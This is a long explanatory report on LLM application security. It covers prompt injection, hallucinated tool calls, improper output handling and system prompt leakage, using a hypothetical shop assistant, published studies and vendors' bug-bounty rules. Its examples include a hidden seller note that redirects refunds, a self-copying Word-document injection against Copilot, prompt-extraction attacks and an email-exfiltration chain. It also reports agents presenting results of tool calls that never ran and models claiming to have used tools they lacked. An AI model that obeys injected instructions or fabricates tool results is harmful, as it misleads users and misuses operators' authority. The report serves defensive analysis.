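# Hallucinated tool calls, insecure output handling and system prompt leakage in LLM applications

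## How an LLM application turns model text into actions

Hallucinated tool calls, insecure output handling and system prompt leakage are security weaknesses of software built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model hallucinates a tool call when it requests an operation that assumes something false, for example that a function, file or web address exists. Insecure output handling means that other software acts on the model's text without checking it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, used that name until 2024 and now calls the flaw improper output handling. System prompt leakage is the disclosure of instructions that a developer gave the model and did not mean users to read.

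An LLM by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a payment. An *LLM application* is software that sends text to a model and uses what comes back, and the weaknesses covered in this report arise where the software and the model exchange text. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, lists the parts such a system may have besides the model: a user interface, databases, programming interfaces, and modules that process input and output. It argues that a security assessment has to cover all of them.

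### One request, step by step

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service assistant on its website. A logged-in customer types that order A-10442 has not arrived and asks for a refund. The shop has connected the assistant to a few common kinds of functions, or *tools*. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives account lookup and refunds for lost orders as typical examples.

The *harness* is the conventional software that runs the exchange. It first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives for one response. The context begins with the *system prompt*, the developer's instructions, which customers do not see. In the shop's system prompt, the developer tells the model to be polite, to discuss only the shop's business, and to refund lost orders up to £50 without involving staff. The harness also adds descriptions of the tools, then any earlier messages,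 then the customer's new one. Each item has a role. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, lists the roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant.

Here is a description of the shop's lookup tool in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order. Returns items, delivery status and amount paid.",
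  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The order number, e.g. A-10001"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The developer writes the tool descriptions, and the provider's software merges them with the system prompt. The template in Anthropic's *Define tools* combines an introductory sentence, formatting rules and the tool descriptions, followed by the developer's own instructions, into one text. Tool descriptions are therefore part of the *hidden context*, which is everything the model receives and the user does not see. The model receives a function's description and, later, its result, but not its code.

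Software now splits the context into *tokens*, short pieces of text that it represents as whole numbers, and the model produces new tokens that continue the sequence. Converted back into text, they make either a reply to the customer or a tool call. In this case:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_order",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-10442" }
}
```

The model supplied the name `get_order` and the value `A-10442`. The `id` links the later result to this call. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *Better Models* (2026) that training has taught the model to write calls in a certain format with special markers, and the receiving software recognises the format and treats it as a request.

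By default, the model tends to follow the tool's description when it writes a call, but it can deviate. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* documents a stricter setting, in which the software blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema. The call then always names an available tool, and a field for a number of passengers holds 2 rather than "two". Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 usually got the edit right when calling a file-editing tool, but added fields that were not in the schema in about 20% of attempts to continue one user's session. Older Claude models did not do this, and strict mode ended the problem in his runs. Applications can handle such faulty calls differently. His harness rejected them, while Anthropic's own coding harness, by his reading of its code, silently drops unknown fields and carries on.

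Even strict mode enforces only the format of the arguments. `A-99999` and `A-10442` both fit the schema, so the shop's own code has to check whether the order exists and belongs to the logged-in customer.

The harness next finds the function with the matching name and runs it. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The function runs with the application's credentials, using a database account that can read every customer's orders and, for the refund tool, the shop's account with its payment company. The customer lacks this access but can influence the model's text, which directs a program that has it. OpenAI advises developers to leave as little as possible to the model. If the customer has already picked the order from a menu, the refund function should have no order-number parameter, and ordinary code should fill in the number.

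Some tools run outside the application. Anthropic, for example, executes web searches on its own servers and usually feeds the results to the model before the application receives anything. The shop's harness then can't block the search, because it receives the call only after the search has run.

The lookup shows that the courier lost the parcel and that the customer paid £32. The harness appends this result to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. If the function had failed, the harness could have appended an error message instead. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude responds to an invalid-request error with two or three corrected attempts before it apologises to the user. On the second pass, the model produces a call to the refund tool, and the harness runs it and appends the confirmation. On the third pass, the model writes a reply. The loop ends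 when the model's output contains no more calls. The shop's loop may take three passes, but Bolin notes that a coding agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn, with the results accumulating in the context.

Finally, the harness passes the reply to the customer's browser, which displays it. The browser is a *sink*, a component that acts on text it receives. The order database and the payment service are also sinks, and a shell (a program that runs typed commands) would be another if the shop had connected one.

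### Why a model names things that do not exist

The model never looks anything up by itself in this loop. If the shop had provided no lookup tool, the model could still answer the customer with a delivery date, because a date is a likely continuation of a question about a delivery. Anthropic tells developers that the model needs a tool to fetch anything outside its training data or specific to their system.

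Researchers call the resulting errors *hallucinations*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as instances where "a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for and got three wrong answers, which were a statistical term, an investment fund and a group purchase.

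Their explanation starts from what a model can learn by predicting the next word. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so the model gets them right. A person's birthday may appear once or never, and no pattern allows anyone to work it out. The proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts plausible texts into valid and erroneous ones, according to whether the model gives them a probability above a certain threshold. If *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* the set of erroneous ones, then

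error rate of generation ≥ 2 × error rate of classification − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text, taken over all the texts above the threshold. Both corrections are small in the cases of interest: a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and training on next-word prediction tends to keep δ low. Since nobody can classify patternless facts reliably, a model that generates them must often err. In a simplified setting the bound becomes concrete. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

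This applies to models that have had only their initial training. Later training lowers the error rate, and a model can avoid the error altogether by answering that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues find that most benchmarks discourage that answer by giving it no more credit than a wrong one. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

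The paper does not discuss the names of software components, but its argument fits them well. Suppose the shop's help pages have addresses ending in `/help/returns` and `/help/delivery`. A model can easily continue this pattern, but whether a particular page exists is a one-off fact. The model can therefore produce `/help/lost-parcels`, a correctly formed address that may not lead to a page. Function names also follow patterns that a model can continue without knowing which functions exist. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to non-existent functions among five kinds of tool-calling hallucination.

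### Instructions and data in one context

When the shop's model writes its reply, the context holds text from the developer, the customer, and whoever filled in the order record, who have very different levels of authority. Suppose outside sellers on the shop's marketplace can edit a notes field in the record, and one seller writes there that the assistant must deny refunds and send complaints to the seller's own address. The harness fetches the record and appends it to the context as usual. The note is then in the same stream of text as the shop's refund policy, and the model may well act on it.

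This is *prompt injection*, text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as here, and direct when the attacker types it into the chat. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. David C writes that the model does not distinguish between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

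Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the same point formally. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and it uses one conversion table for everything. The word "refund" gets the same vector whether the developer or the seller wrote it, and nothing in the vector marks the source. Now imagine the best possible procedure for telling from the model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, it errs at the rate

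½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text have identical representations to 1 when they have no overlap. Only complete separation brings the error to zero. For the initial vectors overlap is certain, since instructions and data share a vocabulary. Deeper in the model, where the vectors also reflect position and surrounding text, the proof simply assumes it. The assumption looks reasonable given what Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found in experiments: models judge the source of a text largely by how it sounds, even when its role label contradicts that. The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention inside such a model. It gives no figure for how often attacks succeed.

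Older technologies had the same fault, and engineers fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how people could control telephone switches by whistling the right tones into the receiver, until a new standard in the 1980s moved commands to a separate channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries stop those commands from running by fixing the structure of the query before inserting what the user typed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this remedy does not work for LLMs because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, and natural language has no such grammar. Developers can mark off untrusted text with delimiters, labels and warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*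 (2026) calls useful practices but not a hard security boundary.

David C concludes that developers should stop expecting a complete fix and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an agent that outsiders can persuade to misuse the privileges it has been given. On this view, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. Developers still have a good deal of control, because Pant and colleagues' theorem does not apply to decisions made outside the model. For example, the shop can move its £50 limit from the system prompt, where a seller's note could override it, into the refund function, which will then reject any larger sum whatever text the model produces.

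### Where the flaws arise in the shop's assistant

A tool call is only text until the application runs it. The model might have written `cancel_shipment`, a function the shop never built, or an order number that is one digit off. An unknown function name usually leads to an error message and another attempt. A wrong number that matches someone else's order is worse, because the function will run. If the application can open web addresses or install software, an address or package name the model invented may also turn out to exist.

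The application sends the model's reply to a browser, which treats some text as formatting or code. If the shop also lets the model write database searches, the application sends those to a database, which treats them as commands. Improper output handling means passing model output to a component like these, called a sink, without the validation or encoding that the sink requires. A developer who would never pass a customer's input straight to the database may do so with the model's text because it looks like the application's own product, even though the customer and the seller have both influenced it.

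The hidden instructions, including the refund policy and the tool descriptions, are in the context on every pass, so the model can repeat them as readily as it repeats the delivery status. A customer who learns the £50 threshold knows what size of claim avoids a human check. The developer can add a line telling the model to keep the instructions secret, but that line is also only text in the context, and the model may fail to follow it, just as it may with the refund policy.

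## When a model's error becomes a security vulnerability

The seriousness of an error such as a wrong order number depends heavily on the software around the model, so four terms that people often confuse need separate definitions.

A *model flaw* is a model's tendency to produce wrong or unwanted output, such as inventing order numbers or following instructions in a seller's note. An *application vulnerability* is a weakness in the application as a whole that lets someone do something they have no right to do. An *exploit* is an input or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An *accident* is harm that nobody intended.

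An application can be vulnerable even when its model makes no mistakes. Suppose the shop's lookup tool returns any order by number, without checking that it belongs to the logged-in customer. If a customer asks about A-10443, which is a neighbour's order, the model passes the number to the tool and the customer can read the order. Conversely, if a model invents order numbers every day but the shop checks who owns each order, the errors mostly waste time.

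### A test in three conditions

The following test is a working definition and not an industry standard. A model's output gives rise to a vulnerability when:

1. someone can predict or influence the output;
2. a component acts on it with authority that this person lacks; and
3. nothing independent of the model checks it first.

A customer influences the output by typing, and a seller by editing the notes field. But an attacker who can predict the output doesn't need to influence it. Someone who knows which web address a model tends to invent can set up a site there without sending the model any input.

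Authority means the permissions of the program that acts, such as the shop's database account. A check is independent if it works even when the model's text is wrong or hostile. Code that compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer is independent, but an instruction in the system prompt to make that comparison is not. A second model that reviews the first one's output may not be independent, because the same seller's note could affect both models.

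Standard definitions are broader than the three conditions, which cover only harm that passes through the model's output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system or its procedures, controls or implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. NIST counts human error and equipment failure as threat sources, so a weakness that only leads to accidents qualifies. The CVE Program, which assigns public identifiers to known vulnerabilities, looks for a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A user who can crash the shop's assistant for everyone with one enormous request has found a vulnerability in that sense, even though no component acted on the model's output with borrowed authority.

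### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the shop allows 30. This may cost the shop money, but it fails the second condition because no program acts on the answer. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) looks for counterparts to OWASP's ten LLM risks in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It finds counterparts for improper output handling but none for misinformation. It attributes misinformation to the way models generate text, not to a mistake in the software.

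The answer can change if an outsider plants the false text. Google runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities in its AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it covers attacks that persistently insert web-page code into what other users see on a Google-branded site, as long as the result would make convincing phishing. In that case a component does act, because the site displays the attacker's content under Google's name, which the attacker has no right to use.

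A user may also attack only their own session, for instance with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. If a chatbot then writes something rude at the user's request, nobody has gained any authority. The first reason Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives for not rewarding jailbreaks is that they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess.

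This reasoning works for a plain chatbot but can mislead when the session includes tools, because the risk then depends on whose authority the tools act with. A customer who persuades the shop's assistant to refund a parcel that did arrive has also stayed within one session, but the money belongs to the shop.

The shop might also ask an *agent*, an LLM application that works through many tool calls on its own, to tidy up old test records, and the agent might delete live orders instead. If nobody predicted or steered the command, this is an accident, though NIST's definition would still cover the missing safeguard. But if the agent reads sellers' notes before choosing what to delete, a seller could have written a note that led to the same command. In that case, the application was already vulnerable, and the accident revealed it. An investigator should therefore ask both why the model produced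 the output and who could have caused it on purpose.

A low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of security. A model that issues a destructive command once in 100,000 runs may be safe enough for some purposes if the error occurs at random, but an attacker who finds an input that reliably triggers the error can cause it at will.

In the last case, a coding agent tries to install a *package* whose name its model made up. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programs download by name from a public registry. The installation fails and the agent gets an error message if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has, the attacker's code runs with the permissions of whoever started the agent.

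If outsiders could predict the name and the agent would install it unchecked, the application was vulnerable before anyone registered the name. Registration changes nothing in the application and is a step in exploiting the existing weakness. A name that the model produces only once is much less useful to an attacker, who has no good way to guess it, so it is important to measure whether models repeat the names they invent.

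### Is the application or the model at fault?

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a study of how 264 AI companies handle vulnerability reports, describes two views of AI flaws. One looks only at outcomes, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection. This view favours blaming the application, because any source of text can be hostile. Web developers have long been expected to treat form fields that way, and a model that reads strangers' documents is no safer a source. David C's advice to treat the model as a confusable deputy fits this view.

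The other view holds that AI flaws are special because they come from rules that the model inferred from data and no programmer wrote. A developer cannot list the mistakes such a system will make, and often cannot repair them either, because another company trains the model. It therefore seems unfair to blame the application for an error that nobody could foresee.

A developer doesn't need to foresee the model's errors if they can define which actions are permitted, as with the £50 limit in the shop's refund function. This weakens the argument from foresight.

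For some tasks, no such rule is available. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Hidden instructions in a Word document make Copilot alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file, which can then infect the next document. Microsoft issued two patches, but neither fixed the underlying flaw. Copilot is meant to rewrite reports, so ordinary code can't easily tell a malicious change to a figure from one the user wanted. It is reasonable to blame the model's inability to keep instructions apart from data, but Microsoft chose to let the model write to the file and could require a person to approve the changes.

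Under the three-condition test, the application's developer bears most of the responsibility, because they decide what authority a component has and what checks apply before it acts. The model's maker mainly affects the first condition, by making harmful output harder to provoke.

A report about a model's behaviour may be handled by neither the application maker nor the model's developer. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, but OpenAI has excluded most complaints about model behaviour from its security bounty. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward such reports or say which AI services they depend on and where to report problems with them.

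### What the companies' own rules cover

These rules affect more than the payments. Microsoft and Google assign CVE identifiers for their own products, so their judgement largely determines which flaws enter the public record.

Of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues examined, 96 had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their rules. These 48 were most consistent about flaws defined by their consequences. Improper access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, and authorisation failures in all eight. Prompt injection was in scope in ten of 14 mentions, jailbreaking in three of 11, and hallucination in one of seven. Eight companies justified exclusions by the lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was expected model behaviour.

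A vendor may fix an AI-related flaw even if its rules don't mention AI. The rules for the coding tool Cursor had no AI clause, yet its maker patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

OpenAI's objection is partly that model safety issues are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. The July 2024 version of its security bounty rules said that they "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" for this reason. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, still quote that sentence as OpenAI's policy. The 2024 rules excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations, including cases where a model only pretends to be a computer running code. They also excluded real code running inside ChatGPT's *sandbox*, an isolated environment built for running code. Problems with prompts and responses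 qualified only if they had an additional, directly verifiable security impact on an OpenAI service.

In March 2026 OpenAI widened what it pays for by opening a separate Safety Bug Bounty for serious risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remain out of scope. The new programme covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. If no independent check intervenes, such an attack meets all three conditions of the test for a vulnerability, although OpenAI pays for it as a safety issue. OpenAI staff may move reports between the safety and security programmes.

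The 50% threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

Google appears to have dropped prompt injection as a reward category while still paying for reports of its harmful effects. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered prompt injections that victims can't see and that change their accounts or property, but excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in the user's own session. In October 2025 Google moved AI reports to a dedicated programme. SecurityWeek reported at the launch that the programme puts both prompt injection and jailbreaks out of scope. Yet its top reward of $20,000 is for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and prompt injection is an obvious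 way to do that.

Microsoft first added categories for AI flaws to its severity rules in August 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). It now rates a prompt injection as critical if, without any action by the victim, an attacker can steal the victim's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf. If the victim has to click, the rating drops one level to important. Microsoft's Copilot bounty, whose rules were last revised in October 2026, normally pays nothing for injections that affect only the attacker, hallucinated code execution or system prompt leaks. Manipulating the model's responses can earn up to $8,000, compared with $30,000 for injecting code.

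All three companies thus apply something close to the second condition. They hardly need to state the third separately, because a researcher who demonstrates the harm has also shown that no check prevented it.

### The Copilot reports of early 2026

In early 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell publicly challenged Microsoft's rules by publishing four issues in Copilot. According to the security company TecnetOne, Russell got Copilot to reveal its system prompt through both direct and indirect prompt injection, bypassed its file-type restrictions by uploading a file in a different encoding, and ran commands in its isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases, stating that the issues "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the blog HackingPassion. TecnetOne reports that Microsoft closed them because the effects stayed within the user's own session and Russell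 had gained no unauthorised data or extra privileges.

Russell replied that other assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude, reject the same inputs. If so, Microsoft can't blame the behaviour on an unavoidable limit of language models. But a preventable defect may still be harmless. The Word worm, by contrast, clearly harms other people and still works after two fixes. Both sides of the Copilot argument tended to confuse whether a flaw is a vulnerability with whether anyone can repair it.

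Based on the published facts, Microsoft's decision is defensible for the file upload and the commands. Russell got past a filter, but the file ended up in an environment he was already allowed to use. The decision would have been harder to defend if he had escaped from that environment or reached another customer's files through it.

The indirect injection is a harder case for Microsoft because someone other than the user can supply the instruction. Here it exposed only the system prompt, which Microsoft does not treat as a security boundary. Alibaba and Baidu, however, rated similar leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities when Yang and colleagues reported them. A hidden instruction with a more harmful aim could enter the context the same way and meet all three conditions.

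Microsoft has acted when researchers showed such harm. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) describes an attack that combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws to steal emails, security codes and confidential files after one click by the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) and scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, partly because the victim had to click. The security company Varonis called it critical, but both companies agreed that it was a vulnerability.

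## Hallucinated tool calls: kinds, frequency and causes

A hallucinated tool call that fails usually only wastes time, but one that executes has the application's permissions. Researchers have mostly counted the failed calls, which are easier to find because they produce error messages.

### A formal definition

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, define a hallucinated tool call by what it presupposes. A call is hallucinated if at least one condition that it takes for granted is false just before it would run. In symbols,

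H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }.

Here *a* is the proposed call and *s* is the state of the environment, including the files on disk, the current folder, the installed packages and the tools available in the harness. φ(a) is the set of conditions that the call presupposes. The function ψ checks one condition, *p*, against the state and returns true or false. H(a, s) is the set of conditions that are false, and the call is hallucinated if this set is not empty.

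In one of the paper's examples, an agent working in the folder `/repo` proposes the command `python reproduce.py`, which runs a script of that name. The call presupposes two things:

φ(a) = { `/repo` exists, `/repo/reproduce.py` exists }.

The folder exists but the script does not, so

H(a, s) = { `/repo/reproduce.py` exists },

and the call is hallucinated. If the agent first writes the script and then issues the same command, H is empty and the call is sound. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the text of the command alone.

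The definition applies regardless of why the model made the assumption, so it covers reasonable guesses as well as inventions. A programmer who forgets that a new computer lacks a common package makes the same mistake, but few people would call that a hallucination.

### Five kinds of error

People use "tool hallucination" for at least five errors, which the online shop's assistant can illustrate.

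| Kind | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent tool | The model calls `cancel_shipment`, which the shop never built | The harness returns an error |
| Wrong tool | The model calls the refund tool when the customer only asked where the parcel was | The call runs |
| Malformed arguments | The model calls `get_order` without an order number | The harness rejects the call, if it checks the format |
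| Invented resource | The model tries to open a help page that does not exist | The call fails for as long as the page does not exist |
| Valid call with a wrong argument | The model looks up A-10443 instead of A-10442 | The call runs and returns someone else's order |

The formula covers the nonexistent tool, the malformed arguments and the invented resource, but not the wrong tool or the wrong argument, because those calls pass every check that software can make on the environment. The refund tool exists, and so does order A-10443. φ(a) could include the condition "this is the order the customer means", but inspecting the database would not show whether it is true. Shan and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases and study calls that are "fundamentally unexecutable as intended".

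That limit is sensible for a study of wasted effort, but it excludes some of the most dangerous calls. If an attacker registers a package name that a model tends to invent, the condition "this package exists" becomes true, so the formula no longer counts a call using that name as hallucinated, even though the call is now dangerous.

Studies define hallucinated tool calls differently, so their rates are hard to compare. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes the use of a real but irrelevant tool.

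### How often coding agents make such calls

Shan and colleagues also made the largest count considered here. They started from a public collection of 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model read, edit and run the code in a software project to resolve a reported problem, or issue. For each issue they kept at most one failed run and one successful run, which left 3,560 failures and 838 successes. Automatic rules picked out calls that had crashed or that the file editor had rejected. Two of the researchers then compared each of these calls with the exact state of the files at that point, and a third settled disagreements.

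They confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls (7.9%) were hallucinated, with at least one in 43.9% of the 4,398 runs. About 43% of the hallucinated calls involved files or folders, and another 42% involved Python names, such as a module that was not installed or a function that a module did not contain. In one case, the agent tried to import `env` from a module that had `Env` but not `env`. Most of the rest did not follow a tool's required format. Just 101 runs contained 1,220 of these format errors, so a few agents evidently repeated the same kind of mistake many times.

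The runs came from the cloud company Nebius, which generated them to train its own coding agents. Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* explains that the company used various open-weight models, which anyone can download. In later rounds these were mostly versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B that Nebius had trained further on earlier runs. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The original Qwen2.5-72B solved 14.8% of a sample of 50 test issues.

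Failures make up 81% of the sample and 83% of the full collection, so restoring the original proportions would barely change the overall rate of 43.9%. Keeping only one run per issue stopped easy issues from dominating the successes. The full collection has 13,389 successful runs but, according to Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, only 838 solved issues, or about 16 successes for each. Giving hard and easy issues the same weight probably raises the rate for successful runs somewhat.

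The models' low success rate matters more. Hallucinated calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. If those rates stayed the same and agents solved 80% of issues, about 35% of runs would contain hallucinated calls. The gap between the two rates does not show that hallucinated calls cause failure. Failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful ones 16, so failed runs had more opportunities for error. The per-call rates were closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

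The survey counted a call only if it produced an error, so it missed false calls that ran without one. This also helps explain why files and Python names dominate, since a missing file or module normally stops a program at once. The mix would be quite different for the shop's assistant, which handles orders and refunds.

Shan and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen3.8. Their automatic checker flagged hallucinated calls in 79 of 475 runs, or 17%. Nobody labelled these runs by hand, and in earlier tests the checker had missed 28% of such calls in failed runs and 47% in successful ones. The drop from 43.9% to 17% therefore overstates any improvement. The agent still solved 48 of the 79 tasks when the checker only recorded its warnings.

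### Whether agents recover

In the older runs, an agent that recovered needed a median of three more steps and about 22,400 tokens before its intended command worked. In 30.3% of the 1,606 cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never recovered.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested how well agents recover from faulty tool calls. They took records of agents working through 200 tasks with online tools, cut each record off partway, added a faulty call and had the agent continue from there. The table shows by how many percentage points each fault lowered the share of tasks completed.

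| Model | Wrong tool | Empty parameter | Wrong parameter name | Wrong parameter value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

A wrong tool or an empty parameter barely affected Qwen2.5-72B, but a wrong parameter value lowered its score by 13 points, almost as much as for the version a tenth of its size. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following formats but not much better at reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that an empty parameter tends to produce an error message, which the agent can use to detect the problem, whereas a wrong value can produce a normal reply. Xiong and colleagues also observe that agents tend to trust the reply and carry on.

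*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) isolated the effect of a wrong argument value. Seven models did the same tasks twice with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In one run, the harness changed an argument in the first call to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester for London or another patient's identifier. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. In the 376 pairs where the altered run produced no format errors, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Across all pairs, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

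These figures come from a difficult setting. The harness did not show the models which parameters each tool took, which explains much of the high error rate seen even without interference. It also changed the argument after the model had written it, so the agent could notice the problem only from the tool's reply. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The result is still worrying for applications that handle personal records, because a lookup of the wrong patient succeeds without any error.

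Gurram's work also suggests that other studies may underestimate the damage. When three language models scored the same pairs of runs, the measured effect of the wrong argument was only 2.5 points instead of 22. The models had a description of the task but no correct answer, so they could not check whether a reported temperature belonged to the right city. Xiong and colleagues also used a benchmark scored by a language model, which may partly explain GPT-4o's small losses.

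### Errors that the harness causes

Some agents make the opposite mistake and report the result of a call that never ran. Gurram found this in between 0% and 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The harness was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs with no executed call, the model wrote both a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without calling the tool, so the answer contained a result the model had predicted.

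A different interface can change this behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with its built-in function-calling format. A developer who sees invented results should therefore check that the harness stops the model's output after a tool request and waits for the reply.

### Does training in reasoning make it worse?

Many recent models *reason*, meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Developers encourage this mainly by training models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Yin and colleagues argue that this training makes tool hallucination more common.

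Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, uses 296 tools and requests that a model can't fulfil without them, but the model never gets the tool it needs. In the no-tool test, the model has no tools and the user asks for one by name, for example to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both tests is that the right tool is unavailable. Qwen2.5-7B instead responded that it had used the restaurant tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". DeepSeek-R1, another model, judges the responses, and the score is the percentage it marks as hallucinated.

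The main results compare models before and after a change that adds or strengthens reasoning. The first row is a control, in which Yin and colleagues trained the model to use tools without writing out any reasoning.

| Model and change | No-tool test | Distractor test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tool use without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tool use with reasoning | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
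| Qwen3-32B, reasoning switched on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| DeepSeek 671B, V3 compared with R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, standard compared with "Thinking" | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B only on school mathematics problems. Its hallucination rates on both tests still rose steadily as its mathematics improved. Since this training involved no tools, the increase can't simply be a result of the model learning to call them habitually.

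The model trained on tool use had not become much worse at following instructions in general, either. Its score on one standard test of instruction following fell from 62.4 to 59.8, while its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the training was a success.

The evidence that reasoning itself is the cause is weaker. The models trained with and without reasoning had the same data, rewards and settings, but the one trained with reasoning improved much more on the training task. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model reached only 0.28. Hallucination may have increased because training changed one model more than the other, regardless of any effect of the written reasoning.

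The no-tool test also measures something slightly different from hallucinated calls. A user who names a tool implies that it exists, so a model that goes along with the request may be following the user's false premise. The judge's rules also count a direct answer as a hallucination, even without a tool call. Such an answer may mislead the user, but the harness has nothing to execute. The distractor test is closer to the security problem because the model has a real tool to misuse.

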